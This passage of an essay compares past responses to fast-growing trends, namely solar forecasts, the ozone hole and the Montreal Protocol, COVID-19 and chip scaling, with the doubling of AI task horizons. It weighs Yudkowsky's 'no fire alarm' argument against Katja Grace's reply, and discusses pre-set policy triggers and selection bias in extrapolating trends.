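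Forecasters of solar power made the opposite mistake. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected about 240 by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied one doubling every six years, while actual capacity doubled about every two. The IEA's later reports repeatedly projected that yearly installations would level off, but installations kept rising.

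The IEA says its main scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts, which is a fair defence of any single edition. But cheaper panels led governments and companies to plan more ambitiously, and larger orders made panels cheaper still, so a scenario that held policy fixed left out part of what drove the growth. A forecast of AI horizons has the same weakness if it holds AI's contribution to research fixed.

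### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Production of the main CFCs had been growing by roughly 10% a year, which doubles it every seven years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. The ban cost consumers little because other propellants were available. Production fell for a while, then grew again as other uses expanded.

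In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Existing models had predicted a slow global decline, not a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It initially required them only to freeze and then halve their consumption of CFCs, but in 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

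The agreement came 13 years after the hypothesis but only 28 months after news of the hole. The hole probably made delay harder to defend in public, but it can't fully explain the agreement. Governments had signed a framework treaty two months before the British paper appeared, and when negotiators finished, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later insisted that negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of the talks.

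Industry's position also changed. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had fought regulation in the 1970s but backed international limits in 1986. CFCs were a small part of its business, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm and Grace's reply

The ozone hole was a surprise that most people accepted as a sign of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that there will never be such a sign for AI. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling out a questionnaire. People who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody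 reacted.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group try to appear calm because they don't want to look frightened, and each takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. He argues that a fire alarm mainly creates common knowledge, so that everyone knows everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, but people can still argue about what the smoke means.

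Yudkowsky expects all signs of advanced AI to be open to dispute in this way. After any impressive result, critics can say that the task was easier than people thought, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Experts are a poor guide too, because they judge how far off an advance is by how hard the work feels with current tools. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. People further from the leading project know even less. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, only two answered.

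Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, disputes the model of how people come to act, pointing out that people often ignore real fire alarms (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put while an alarm rang. Grace thinks alarms mostly work in other ways. They wake people who are asleep, give people more objective evidence to point to than their own sense of smell, or carry the authority of an institution that will object if they stay.

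In her view, people's response to danger usually escalates gradually. Somebody mentions a smell, somebody else goes to look, and concern grows or fades as evidence comes in. Her examples include the ozone layer, where a small group's worries led to a supportive report from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1976 and then to national bans. She agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow, but concludes that they should correct for that bias as evidence accumulates rather than assume that future evidence could never be clear enough.

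The events of 2026 partly fit both Grace's argument and Yudkowsky's. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within days or weeks, and within two months the head of Anthropic was calling for slower development, which looks like Grace's escalation. But critics such as Gebru and Bender saw the same incidents as ordinary security failures, and the political dispute continued, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

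Yudkowsky's prediction that people would stay in roughly the same state of uncertainty "until very near the end" has held up less well. In 2017 nobody had a measured trend from which to estimate when AI could work autonomously for a month. Neither Wright nor Fermi had such a trend for his own invention, so their mistakes are little evidence of how reliable one would be. METR's chart has narrowed the disagreement for many specialists, though it has not ended it. Yudkowsky could answer that this fits his prediction because the end is now near.

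Grace points out that people build fire alarms, and suggests that wherever people are likely to underreact, someone removed from the situation should set the policy in advance. An official who writes an evacuation rule years before a fire doesn't look frightened, and people who later follow it can say they are just obeying the rule. A task-horizon trigger that a company or regulator adopts early works the same way, because an engineer who stops a training run under it doesn't have to defend a personal judgement that the model is dangerous.

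### What separates the cases

| Trend | Doubling time | Response time | Doublings during the response | Harm people could see by then | Who gained from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | 3 days | 10 days | 3.3 | Deaths in Italy, some in Britain | Almost nobody |
| Components on a chip | 2 years | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 1.5 | None | Chipmakers and their customers |
| CFC production before 1974 | 7 years | 13 years | 1.9 at the old pace | The ozone hole | CFC producers |
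| AI task horizons | 3.6 months | 1.2 to 63 months | 0.3 to 17.5 | Attacks on companies | AI developers and their suppliers |

The response time for COVID-19 runs from 13 March to the lockdown. The Inquiry says it was clear on 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. For chips, the response time is roughly how long companies take to build a factory. For CFCs, it runs from the hypothesis to the protocol, and for AI it covers the range from OpenAI's first training pause to the EU AI Act.

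Britain's response to COVID-19 took by far the fewest days, but it was still too slow. *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* finds that a typical European country took nine days to get from one death to a lockdown, while its epidemic grew about tenfold. The ozone negotiators took 13 years and still prevented most of the damage they feared, because CFC production grew slowly, early bans on spray cans slowed it further, and the harm built up over decades. AI laws and treaties take a length of time closer to that of the ozone talks, but AI task horizons double more than 20 times as fast as CFC production did.

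Visible harm sped up the response to both COVID-19 and CFCs. But COVID-19 deaths lagged infections by weeks, so a government that waited for deaths before acting was responding to a much smaller epidemic than the one it had. AI incidents can lag in a similar way, because an attack shows what released or internal models can do when better ones may already be in training.

Cost and profit probably explain as much as evidence does about which trends people acted on. Chipmakers needed no persuading because heeding the trend made them richer. Limits on CFCs became much easier to agree once the largest producer could expect to sell the replacement. Lockdown had an enormous immediate cost, which gave ministers a strong reason to wait for certainty. Slowing AI is more like lockdown than like the ban on CFCs in spray cans, and it has the added difficulty that the companies that would have to slow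 down profit from the trend. Monitoring and security are more like the ban, since a developer can adopt them and still sell its product.

The comparison also has a selection bias, because people tend to remember the trends that continued. Moore's law is better known than the clock-speed trend, although both looked equally solid in 2002. People also tend to forget false alarms, or to remember them as embarrassments. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a rare paralysis.

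A curve can also fit well for a long time after the cause behind it has changed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted about two thousand years of population estimates with a curve that grew faster than exponentially:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the population would have become infinite. The world's growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and then fell, but in 1990 the actual population, 5.3 billion, was still slightly above the curve's 5.0 billion. Someone who checked only the totals would have thought the curve had predicted well for thirty years. On the predicted date, the population was a little over 8 billion. The case for an infinite task horizon has a better theoretical basis, but a good fit so far would be equally weak evidence for it.

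A crude way to allow for selection is to assume we are seeing a trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted m doublings, the chance that it lasts at least n more is m / (m + n). Task horizons doubled about 16 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Astra's 40 hours, which gives an 89% chance of the two more doublings needed to reach a work-month and a 74% chance of the 5.6 needed to reach a work-year. Clock speeds had doubled 12 times between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and the end of 2002, so the same rule would have given an 86% chance of at least two more doublings on trend. In fact, the clock speed of Intel's desktop processors took until 2024 to double once.
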